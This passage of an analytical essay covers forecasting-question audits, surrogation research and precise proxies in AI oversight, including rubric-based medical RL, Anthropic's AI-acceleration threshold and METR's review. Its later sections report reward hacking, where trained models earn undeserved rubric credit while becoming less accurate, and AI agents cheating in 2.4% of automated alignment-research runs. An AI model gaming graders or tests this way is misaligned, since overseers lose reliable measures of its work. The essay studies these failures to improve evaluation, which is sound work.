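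Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five checkers misses 30% of misreadings. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same one only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, of the time. But suppose that 20% of misreadings come from an assumption they all share, so that none of them notices. For each checker to miss 30% overall, it must miss 12.5% of the rest. The chance that all five miss a misreading is then

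0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125⁵ ≈ 20%

These rates are invented, but they show why agreement between checkers can prove little. Each checker is as good as before, but the group misses about 80 times as many misreadings.

Nobody knows how large the shared fraction is for forecasting questions, but two findings give reason to suspect that it isn't small. The simulated residents of Baltimore agreed with each other more than real people did. Outside forecasters also did not accept about a quarter of the questions they rated from FutureSearch's system, although its AI verifiers had passed all of them.

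Using models from different companies may help, but those models learn from much of the same text. To measure part of the problem, a team can borrow the method of Blair and colleagues and damage some questions on purpose. It might take 20 questions that their principals have approved, change the meaning of 10, and give all 20 to the checkers with the original requests. For example, it could replace the department's own agents with any AI agent, or a leak with a publicly reported leak. The undamaged questions are needed because a checker that flags everything would catch all 10 faults. The test would show how often the checkers all miss the same fault, but only for kinds of misreading that the team had thought of.

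Testing is more likely to reveal other kinds of problem if the official who made the request takes part. An AI can invent 50 futures and pick the 10 on which its versions of the question disagree most, but the official should judge those 10 herself. A few of the futures should come from someone who does the work, such as the clerk who handles 400 invoices a day. The clerk may know of ways to leak data that neither the official nor the AI would think of.

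## Checking the outcome and reporting it back

Suppose the department renews its agents' contract and the leak question resolves No in spring 2030. The forecasters receive their scores, and the work would normally end there, without anyone asking the official whether the harm she worried about in 2027 ever happened. Asking her might take an hour, and a forecasting team that routinely asked would learn how often the answers to its questions fail to match whether the harm occurred.

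### An audit after resolution

Before anyone forecasts, the team files a dated copy of the official's request, her interview answers and her verdicts on the invented futures. After the question resolves, someone who did not help write it prepares a short account of what the department's agents did during the contract. The account leaves out the forecast, the resolution criteria and the question's answer. It should also draw on more than one source, because an account based only on the auditor's findings would omit any leak the auditor missed.

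The official rereads her file, reads the account, and says whether her concern came true or that she can't tell. The team compares her verdict with the question's answer only after she has given it. If they differ, a second person applies the criteria again, in case the first resolver made a mistake. If the second person gets the same answer, the question had a specification error.

Annulment rates and resolver accuracy don't measure whether a question would mislead the principal, because neither involves the principal. Resolver accuracy only compares one person's reading of the criteria with another's. Suppose an agent reveals a woman's secret address, as in one of the invented futures. A careful resolver answers No because the leak affects fewer than 100 people, a second resolver agrees, and nobody has any reason to annul the question. The question counts as a success on both measures,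 although the official would have ended the contract. The low annulment rate and high accuracy that Bosse and colleagues found for AI-written questions therefore don't show how many of those questions would have misled a principal.

### What 100 audited questions could show

The department has too few questions to estimate a rate, but a team that serves many principals might collect 100. Suppose its audit gives these results.

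| | Principal says it came true | Principal says it did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question resolved Yes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Question resolved No | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

There are 8 mismatches, a rate of 8%, with a 95% interval from about 3.5% to 15%. If the true rate were 3.5%, a team would find 8 or more mismatches only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 15%, the team would find 8 or fewer about as rarely.

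Mismatches were much more common among the Yes answers (6 of 30, or 20%) than among the No answers (2 of 70, or about 3%). The interval for the Yes answers is wide, from 8% to 39%, but a principal who hears that one of this team's questions has resolved Yes should look at what happened before acting.

A low overall mismatch rate can also be misleading. If the principals' concerns came true in only 3 of 100 cases and every question resolved No, the rate would be 3%, which looks better than 8%, but the questions would have missed all three cases in which the concerns came true. A team should therefore publish all four cells of the table.

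If the audit finds no mismatches, the true rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of finding none in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

p ≈ 3/n

So if 100 questions show no mismatch, the mismatch rate could still be as high as about 3%, and with 30 questions it could be as high as about 10%. The approximation is too high for very small samples. For the department's five questions it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%, so even if all five matched, the writer could still be getting nearly half of all questions wrong.

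These calculations assume that the questions fail independently. If 20 of the 100 came from a single request and the writer misunderstood it, all 20 could fail together, so the team should count requests as well as questions. It should also report the cases in which principals could not tell whether a question matched. With 8 mismatches and 5 of these unclear cases, the mismatch rate is between 8% and 13% before allowing for chance.

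### Hindsight, changed concerns and long waits

By 2030 the official will know how things turned out, and people who know an outcome tend to believe they saw it coming. If a leak of 60 benefit letters has caused a scandal, she may sincerely remember having worried about small leaks all along. Survey interviewers found that people struggle to reconstruct what they were thinking the day before, and she would have to go back nearly three years. Rereading "riskier" won't help much because the word is still vague, but her filed verdicts on particular cases are harder to reinterpret.

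Her concern may also have changed for good reasons. By 2030 she might care less about leaks than about whether anyone still knows how to process an invoice by hand. The team should ask her separately whether the harm she described in 2027 happened and whether she now wishes she had asked about something else. Her second answer is useful for the next set of questions, but it doesn't show that the question writer made a mistake. If she has changed jobs, her successor will have to rely on the file alone.

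Keeping the answer from her may be impossible, since the auditor works for her department, but the team can at least record whether she knew it. Questions that depend on her decision have a less obvious problem. If a forecast of 60% persuades her to drop the agents, the leak question is void and there is nothing to audit. The forecasts that influence decisions most are therefore among the most likely to be missing from the results.

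A team that wants results within a year can audit only questions that resolve quickly, and these may have a different mismatch rate from questions about slow harms. The team can partly make up for this by applying new criteria to a past period that the principal already knows well. The Medicare breach allowed such a test of the department's first question, which would have resolved No for the half-year in which the agent broke in. But a writer who knows what happened can unintentionally fit the criteria to it.

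No published study appears to have audited forecasting questions in this way, so nobody knows the usual mismatch rate for human writers or AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a related review of how forecasts influenced decisions and what followed. That would show whether officials used a forecast, but they can use one that answers the wrong question.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

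Even when the question is good, the forecast can mislead after it is reported back, because people drop the question's conditions when they repeat it. For example, an official hears that there is "a 10% chance of a leak of at least 100 citizens' data, as judged by the auditor", and three meetings later her colleagues are discussing "the 10% leak risk" as if it covered any leak.

Accounting researchers study a similar slip among managers. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call it surrogation, which means acting as though a measure were the thing it stands for. Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* gives the example of a company that judged its IT technicians by how many help requests they closed per shift. Some picked the easy requests and left hard ones waiting for weeks. This is ordinary gaming, and the technicians may be doing it knowingly. It becomes surrogation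 if they come to believe that closing many requests is the same as giving good service.

In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that managers were most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less so when it depended on several. They attribute this to people replacing a hard question, such as whether customers are satisfied, with an easier one, such as what the satisfaction score is. A second paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), reports that managers who chose the strategy themselves surrogated less. The researchers were surprised that deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference.

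The experiment that best separates surrogation from gaming used chess. Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, had experienced players bet on games in progress. They saw each board along with its material count, which compares the pieces each side has left but ignores where they stand. A chess engine's score, which includes position, is a better guide to who is winning. Two of the games had nearly equal engine scores, 4.34 and 4.36, but material counts of 4 and 0. A good player should bet about the same amount on both, so Bentley measured bias by how much more people bet on games like the first.

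The players bet on ten boards in each of three phases. They bet for themselves in the first and third phases and on behalf of a boss in the second. The boss divided a bonus among four players after seeing their bets and the material counts, but never saw the boards, the engine scores or the results. Every player wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only one group knew that the boss would read them.

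The players whose explanations stayed private began to favour games with a material advantage once they had a boss to impress. They continued to do so in the third phase, when they had no boss and a bias could only cost them money. The players whose boss read their explanations kept betting much as they had at the start. Both groups wrote explanations, so the benefit came from knowing that the boss would read them, even though the boss could not verify them.

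Other evidence is weaker. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 people recruited online to play the manager of a city's water plant and choose among nine cheaper ways to treat the water. All nine kept the water within acceptable limits but might harm its quality. On a scale where higher numbers counted as more surrogation, people with fixed pay chose 4.56 on average, and people who received a fifth of the savings chose 6.98. Whether the city council was rigid or flexible made no significant difference. But the people who shared the savings may simply have wanted the money and understood the risk to the water, so their choices don't necessarily show surrogation.

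*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports that managers were less prone to surrogation, or treating a measure as the goal, when they could adapt their measures, provided that the business environment was changing quickly and their choices had opportunity costs. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, researchers Wang, Chang and Cheng suggest that people who are invited to question a measure remember that it differs from the goal. Their example of surrogation is the bank Wells Fargo, which focused on the number of accounts per customer and ended up with 3.5 million unauthorised accounts. The brain-imaging experiment *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that people who took longer to respond also surrogated less, though taking longer may reflect careful thought rather than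 cause it.

Nobody pays the official according to the forecast, so most of these results apply to her only loosely. Roland Berger's *Making your numbers* mentions later research in which people focused on a number without any incentive, once they knew someone was collecting it. The people around her are more exposed to this effect. Her forecasters earn their scores from a single measure, the arrangement that produced the most surrogation in the first experiments. Her security staff know that the auditor counts only leaks affecting 100 people or more, and may come to consider a leak affecting 60 acceptable.

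If the results carry over, the person who made the request should receive more than one number, along with the forecasters' reasons. She should also choose the questions herself instead of just attending a meeting about them. She could add questions as circumstances change, but the old ones should stay unchanged, or nobody will be able to score the forecasts.

### What officials did with a prediction market

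Surrogation is a danger only if people use the number, and in the US intelligence agencies hardly anyone did. From 2010 to 2020, the agencies had a prediction market on their classified network, where about 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. These were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet an insider told Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market (*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, 2022).

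Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or about IARPA's forecasting tournament. They asked how such projects could become permanent, then sorted the answers by the obstacles they implied. One answer could count under more than one obstacle.

| Obstacle | Interviewees | What some of them said |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | No office was responsible for the market, and managers feared a record of their errors |
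| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers did not see how to act on a probability |
| Unawareness of the forecasts' accuracy | 12 (48%) | One analyst took the market for a pastime of bored colleagues |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts had no time for it |
| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People discount a method they can't see |

Most of the interviewees had some connection with forecasting projects or academic research, and the researchers counted an answer under a heading if any one of them thought it belonged. The order of the top three therefore means little, but the gap between them and the other two is large. Many interviewees thought the forecasts needed a senior champion. One added that a few stories of accurate forecasts affecting high-level decisions would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

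The complaints about lack of interest are mostly about the questions. One interviewee thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. That may be true of foreign policy, but some other decisions do depend on the probability. In the earlier example, the department's official would hire a second team of invoice checkers if the risk of a loss were 50%, but not if it were 25%.

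Samotin and colleagues also asked what should appear next to a probability in an intelligence report. People wanted to know how the platform worked, who had taken part, how accurate earlier forecasts had been and what evidence the current one was based on. Only one of the answers in the paper is about question design, and none mentions that the question might differ from what the reader wanted to know. Survey respondents rarely suspected such a difference either.

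In 2026 the director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation that has worked with several British government departments, argued that the problems begin before anyone writes a question. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, while forecasters spend weeks debating definitions. According to the director, people who build AI forecasting tools keep finding that users want help identifying the important questions more than they want a probability. A bare percentage may not reach a minister, because staff will send the paper back as too technical.

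The director, a former Treasury adviser, wants officials to use numbers, but mainly to expose disagreement. Two colleagues who both say "likely" may find their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. In the director's view, nobody in government cares whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. The director is arguing from experience rather than a systematic study, and the director's organisation offers the kind of help the director recommends. But the argument is consistent with the lack of interest the American interviewees described.

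Defenders of numerical forecasts had already conceded part of this. The Federation of American Scientists' memo blames internal politics for the failure of earlier attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis. It proposes giving officials a simple way to request forecasts, along with displays of the reasoning and disagreements behind each number. Regular briefings would include the forecasts to supplement ordinary analysis.

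The memo treats small gains in accuracy as important. It quotes Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who points out that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars and says that forecasting strategies better by one percentage point would be worth tens of billions. This seems to assume that each point of accuracy saves about 1% of the cost. An extra point will often change no decision, but the gains over many expensive decisions could still be very large.

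The director is right that precision doesn't make a question useful if nobody needed the answer. But once the official has a question she needs answered, she still has to decide whether to believe the 10% forecast, and her best evidence will be the forecasters' record on resolved questions.

### A model report

The following report is for the official deciding on the agents' contract. It assumes that the department kept the threshold of 100 citizens after testing the question. All the figures are invented. The request comes first so that she reads the number as a partial answer to it.

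> You asked whether it is getting riskier to rely on the agents that pay your invoices and update your records. You will decide by the end of July 2027 whether to renew their contract, and you told us that one serious leak of citizens' data would be enough to end it. If you renew, we put the chance of a leak that serious at about 13%. Nobody can score this figure, because it depends partly on our judgment of what you would consider serious. We started from a forecast that an outside auditor will settle, which gives a 10% chance that one of your agents leaks the data of at least 100 citizens between October 2027 and September 2029. Our five forecasters ranged from 6% to 15%. We subtracted 2 percentage points for leaks that would count but do no harm, and added 5 for serious leaks that would not count, such as one that endangers a single person. You said you would renew at 10% but not at 40%.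 The forecasters expect clerks to keep checking what the agents send out. If the clerks are likely to stop, the risk is higher than we have said. We did not estimate the chance of a similar leak if clerks did this work without agents, so we can't tell you how much of the 13% you would avoid by ending the contract. We also did not forecast whether the risk is rising, or how hard it would be to do without the agents in 2029. The forecast leaves out break-ins by other people's agents and leaks that nobody discovers. Wrong payments have a separate forecast. In April 2030 we will ask you whether the leak you were worried about happened. Please answer before you look up the auditor's finding.

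## Precise proxies in the oversight of AI systems

AI developers have the same problem as the department's forecasters. They want a model to give good medical advice, but they can only reward or test it with something they can score. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) uses a framework from the social sciences with four levels, from the broad aim to the score. The background concept is the broad idea, such as good medical advice, and the systematized concept is an explicit definition of it. A measurement instrument, such as a test or grading instructions, applies the definition to particular cases, and the measurements are the results.

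The department's original request was a background concept. The official's interview answers and her verdicts on invented futures systematized it. The resolution criteria are the instrument, and the final Yes or No is the measurement. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. A developer who does this has no written definition to check the instrument against. A later version of their argument, *Position* (2025), includes a step called interrogation, in which researchers ask whether the measurements reflect the concept.

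### How a rubric turns an instruction into a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better answers. This is simple in mathematics, where a program can check the result, but no program can check medical advice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt.

For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, a language model read a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's judgment, and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The model in training then wrote 16 answers to the prompt, and a grader, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria each answer met. In the simplest version, the reward is

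reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a man writes that he has chest pain and can't catch his breath. The rubric below is invented and shorter than a real one.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains what could cause the symptoms | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Lists what to tell a doctor | 0.3 | No | Yes |
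| Avoids recommending home remedies | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

Answers A and B earn the same reward, even though A could save the man's life and B could leave him at home. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle. They got better results when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10.

On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, models trained with rubrics outscored those trained on a grader's unaided marks by up to 31% in relative terms. In another comparison, models trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, while those trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the AI had seen reference answers and 32.0% if it had not. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, worked less well because it missed what each prompt required.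 The expert's reference answer seems to supply some of the meaning that the broad instruction leaves out, as the official's verdicts on particular cases did.

HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it could miss a fault its rubrics share with the training rubrics. Better evidence comes from a multiple-choice science test, where rubric training produced relative gains of up to 7%.

### Good graders with incomplete rubrics

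AI graders can apply a medical criterion about as consistently as doctors do. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares the grader Gemma-4-31B with physicians on 29,511 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. The grader scored 0.698 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, and the physicians, compared with one another, scored 0.672. The choice of grader still affects the results. Gemma-4-31B gave one model a HealthBench score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported using a different grader, and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions.

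Agreement of this kind is like resolver accuracy in forecasting. It shows whether an answer meets a criterion, but not whether the criteria together describe good advice. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with either a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading models check the results.

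With the weak grader, the model increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. Early in medical training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader newly counted as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. Using the strong grader removed much of this error, keeping the figure between 15% and 21%.

Using a strong grader did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. The three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts when they compared medical answers using the rubrics, but they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

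Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting is a reason. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. It is easier for a rubric writer to list the facts that belong in an answer than every way it could mislead a patient. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational. The judges who worked without rubrics were also AI models, and doctors might have been less bothered by the length.

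In a second experiment, reported in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical consultations raised the coverage score by 5 points while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. The same judge scored both, which makes it harder to blame the grader. In one answer, the advice to seek emergency care came only after about two thousand characters. The invented rubric above would give such an answer full credit for mentioning the ambulance, although a frightened man might stop reading before he reached it.

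A rising total score can hide losses like these. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split rubric scores by aspect of quality and found that scores on some aspects fell systematically as the total rose. Their remedies include comparing answers on each aspect separately and using overall preferences between answers to discover aspects that the rubric omits. The second remedy resembles asking voters an open question before giving them a list.

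People have similar complaints about new models. In the review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (November 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. This is a reviewer's impression and doesn't establish that rubric training was the cause.

### When has AI progress doubled?

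Developers also use precise proxies to decide when their models need stronger precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from its models, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The underlying worry is presumably that AI could improve AI faster than people can make it safe.

Cotra (2026) paraphrases the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing the research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

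In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Between those two statements, the evaluation organisation METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly ones with clear answers. The two "doublings" differ in several ways.

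| | Anthropic's threshold | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What is speeding up | Overall capabilities | Capabilities on well-specified tasks |
| Earlier period | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Basis | What the company observes or expects | Test scores and company data, with interviews and staff surveys |
| Role of AI | Plausibly the cause | Probably about 80% of the acceleration |
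| What it leaves out | How likely an expected doubling must be, and how soon | Whether open-ended work is speeding up as much |

The choice of earlier period could by itself change the answer. Suppose progress is now twice the average rate for March 2024 to October 2025, but the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much was 1.25 times that average. The threshold uses that faster rate as its baseline, so progress is only 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 times the baseline. The threshold seems to count the whole acceleration, and a stricter one that counted only AI's share could also change the answer. If AI causes 80% of a doubling, it adds 0.8 to a rate of 1, so AI alone would bring progress to about 1.8 times the old rate.

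METR's central estimate is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports it as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models produces 1.4. Outsiders can't easily choose between these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

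Progress on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of capabilities. This doesn't contradict METR, since models can improve twice as fast and still fall short of a standard, but it shows why the words "well-specified" matter. AP (2026) dropped them from its story's summary, which said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Readers who remember only that sentence are close to surrogation, since they mistake a measure of progress for progress itself.

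A single threshold also hides how near the company is to it. A question about whether the speed-up has reached a factor of 2 resolves No at 1.2 and at just below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described its acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

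Including expectations is useful because a company that waits for a doubling to appear in its data may act too late. But Cotra's paraphrase gives no probability or date, so nobody could later score the expectation. A published forecast such as "a 70% chance of a doubling by June 2027" would be easier to check. Either an observed or an expected doubling also meets the threshold, so someone who hears only that Anthropic has met it may assume that its current models have already doubled the pace. Cotra thinks they have, but the company did not rely on that.

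A Yes also doesn't measure how much danger there is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. An early warning should come before the danger, so crossing the threshold while the risk is low isn't necessarily a fault in the warning.

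Readers also cannot compare this Yes with older answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. An earlier report, from February, relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) criticised that survey for its sample size, its framing and how fine-grained its questions were, and concluded that the results provided little information about the overall level of risk.

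### Fixing known failures and judging research ideas

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that AI does better at safety research when it has a precise score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy, to reduce in small models. Each behavior had three to five public benchmarks. For up to 48 hours, the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it and saw its score.

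Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed on each benchmark, and these shares were combined with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its score is zero. This prevents the trade-offs that a weighted sum, such as the chest pain rubric, allows.

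The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also beat the original models on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which supports using several different indicators. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of runs in which they detected cheating.

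Chen and colleagues define sycophancy as abandoning the truth to agree with a user's stated belief, so a model that no longer does this could still flatter someone who has stated no belief. They define deception as saying, under pressure, something the model knows to be false, which excludes misleading people with true statements.

The second study concerns a goal without an agreed score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart out of five. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched that researcher's choice 60% of the time,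 compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. No other model did clearly better than chance.

With 92 pairs, the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 70%, and it should be wider because some proposals appear in several pairs. The human figure also applies only to these pairs. Before the discussions, researchers had agreed only 53% of the time across all the proposals, close to the 50% expected by chance. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements came from misreading a proposal, 23% from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different priorities.

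A model could disagree with the researchers and be right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing. Other tests of research judgment use different proxies. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gather citations, a measure its creators suspect is flawed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares over 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. Models did poorly on both, so their weakness probably isn't specific to the TASTE labels. In *IdeaTaste*, expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which is evidence against these being overlooked discoveries.

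Different models don't fully explain the contrast between the August studies, because Claude Opus 4.8, which ran the successful agents, was among the models that did no better than chance on TASTE. The tasks differed in how precisely success was defined, but the agents could also test roughly 150 methods for each failure and keep the best, while models taking TASTE had to choose without running an experiment. An agent with poor judgment can still find a good method if it can make enough attempts.

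The two studies also used different human comparisons. In Chen and colleagues' study, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. In TASTE, the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague. The two studies therefore can't show that AI does better than people on measurable safety work and worse on the rest, or how much of the difference is due to having a score. A better test would give two groups of the same agents the same goal, such as reducing deception, with benchmark scores for one group and only a written description for the other. Experts could then judge the results without knowing which group had produced them.

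The comparison shows why the choice of benchmark matters. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid a researcher. At that price, a developer can afford to pursue almost any goal that has a score, even if the score measures the wrong thing.

### Which forecasting checks carry over

The first thing to borrow is a written definition, because every later check compares the score with it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) describes a structured format for such definitions, which AI can help draft, and a worksheet for assessing them. The people who will rely on the result should still approve the definition, as the official did.

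They can also judge invented cases before seeing the criteria. For Anthropic's threshold, the company's directors could say which cases should count as a warning.

| Invented situation | Would it meet the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Progress doubles because the company triples its computing power | No |
| Progress doubles on tests with clear answers but not on open-ended research | Unclear |
| Progress is 1.8 times as fast, and AI does nearly all the research with little human review | No, unless the company expects a doubling |

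If the last case worries the directors most, speed is a poor proxy for what they fear. They should also say what they would do at 1.9 and at 2.1. A large difference between the two plans would be hard to defend when the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9.

Several doctors could each write a rubric for the same medical prompt without seeing the others' work. If their rubrics rank the same answers differently, the choice of rubric matters, and the developer should find out why they differ before training on any of them. Gunjal and colleagues used a form of the invented-cases check to test whether graders could tell practitioner-approved answers from deliberately damaged versions. Rubrics helped graders of every size tested pick the approved answer.

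That check can't be a single test before training, because training changes the answers. A forecasting question seldom affects the events it covers, but a model in training keeps shifting towards whatever the rubric rewards, including faults that were rare when the doctors wrote it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a repeated check in which a stronger grader re-marks the model's answers every 20 training steps. This catches a lenient grader, much as a second resolver catches a mistaken one, but both graders use the same rubric and would miss anything it leaves out.

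To find those, doctors who haven't seen the rubric should compare the model's new answers with its old ones, as the official would read an account of the contract without the resolution criteria. AI judges could do this more cheaply, but they may share the misreadings of the AI that wrote the rubric. The doctors need to read only a sample, and could start with the answers whose rubric scores have risen most since the last check.
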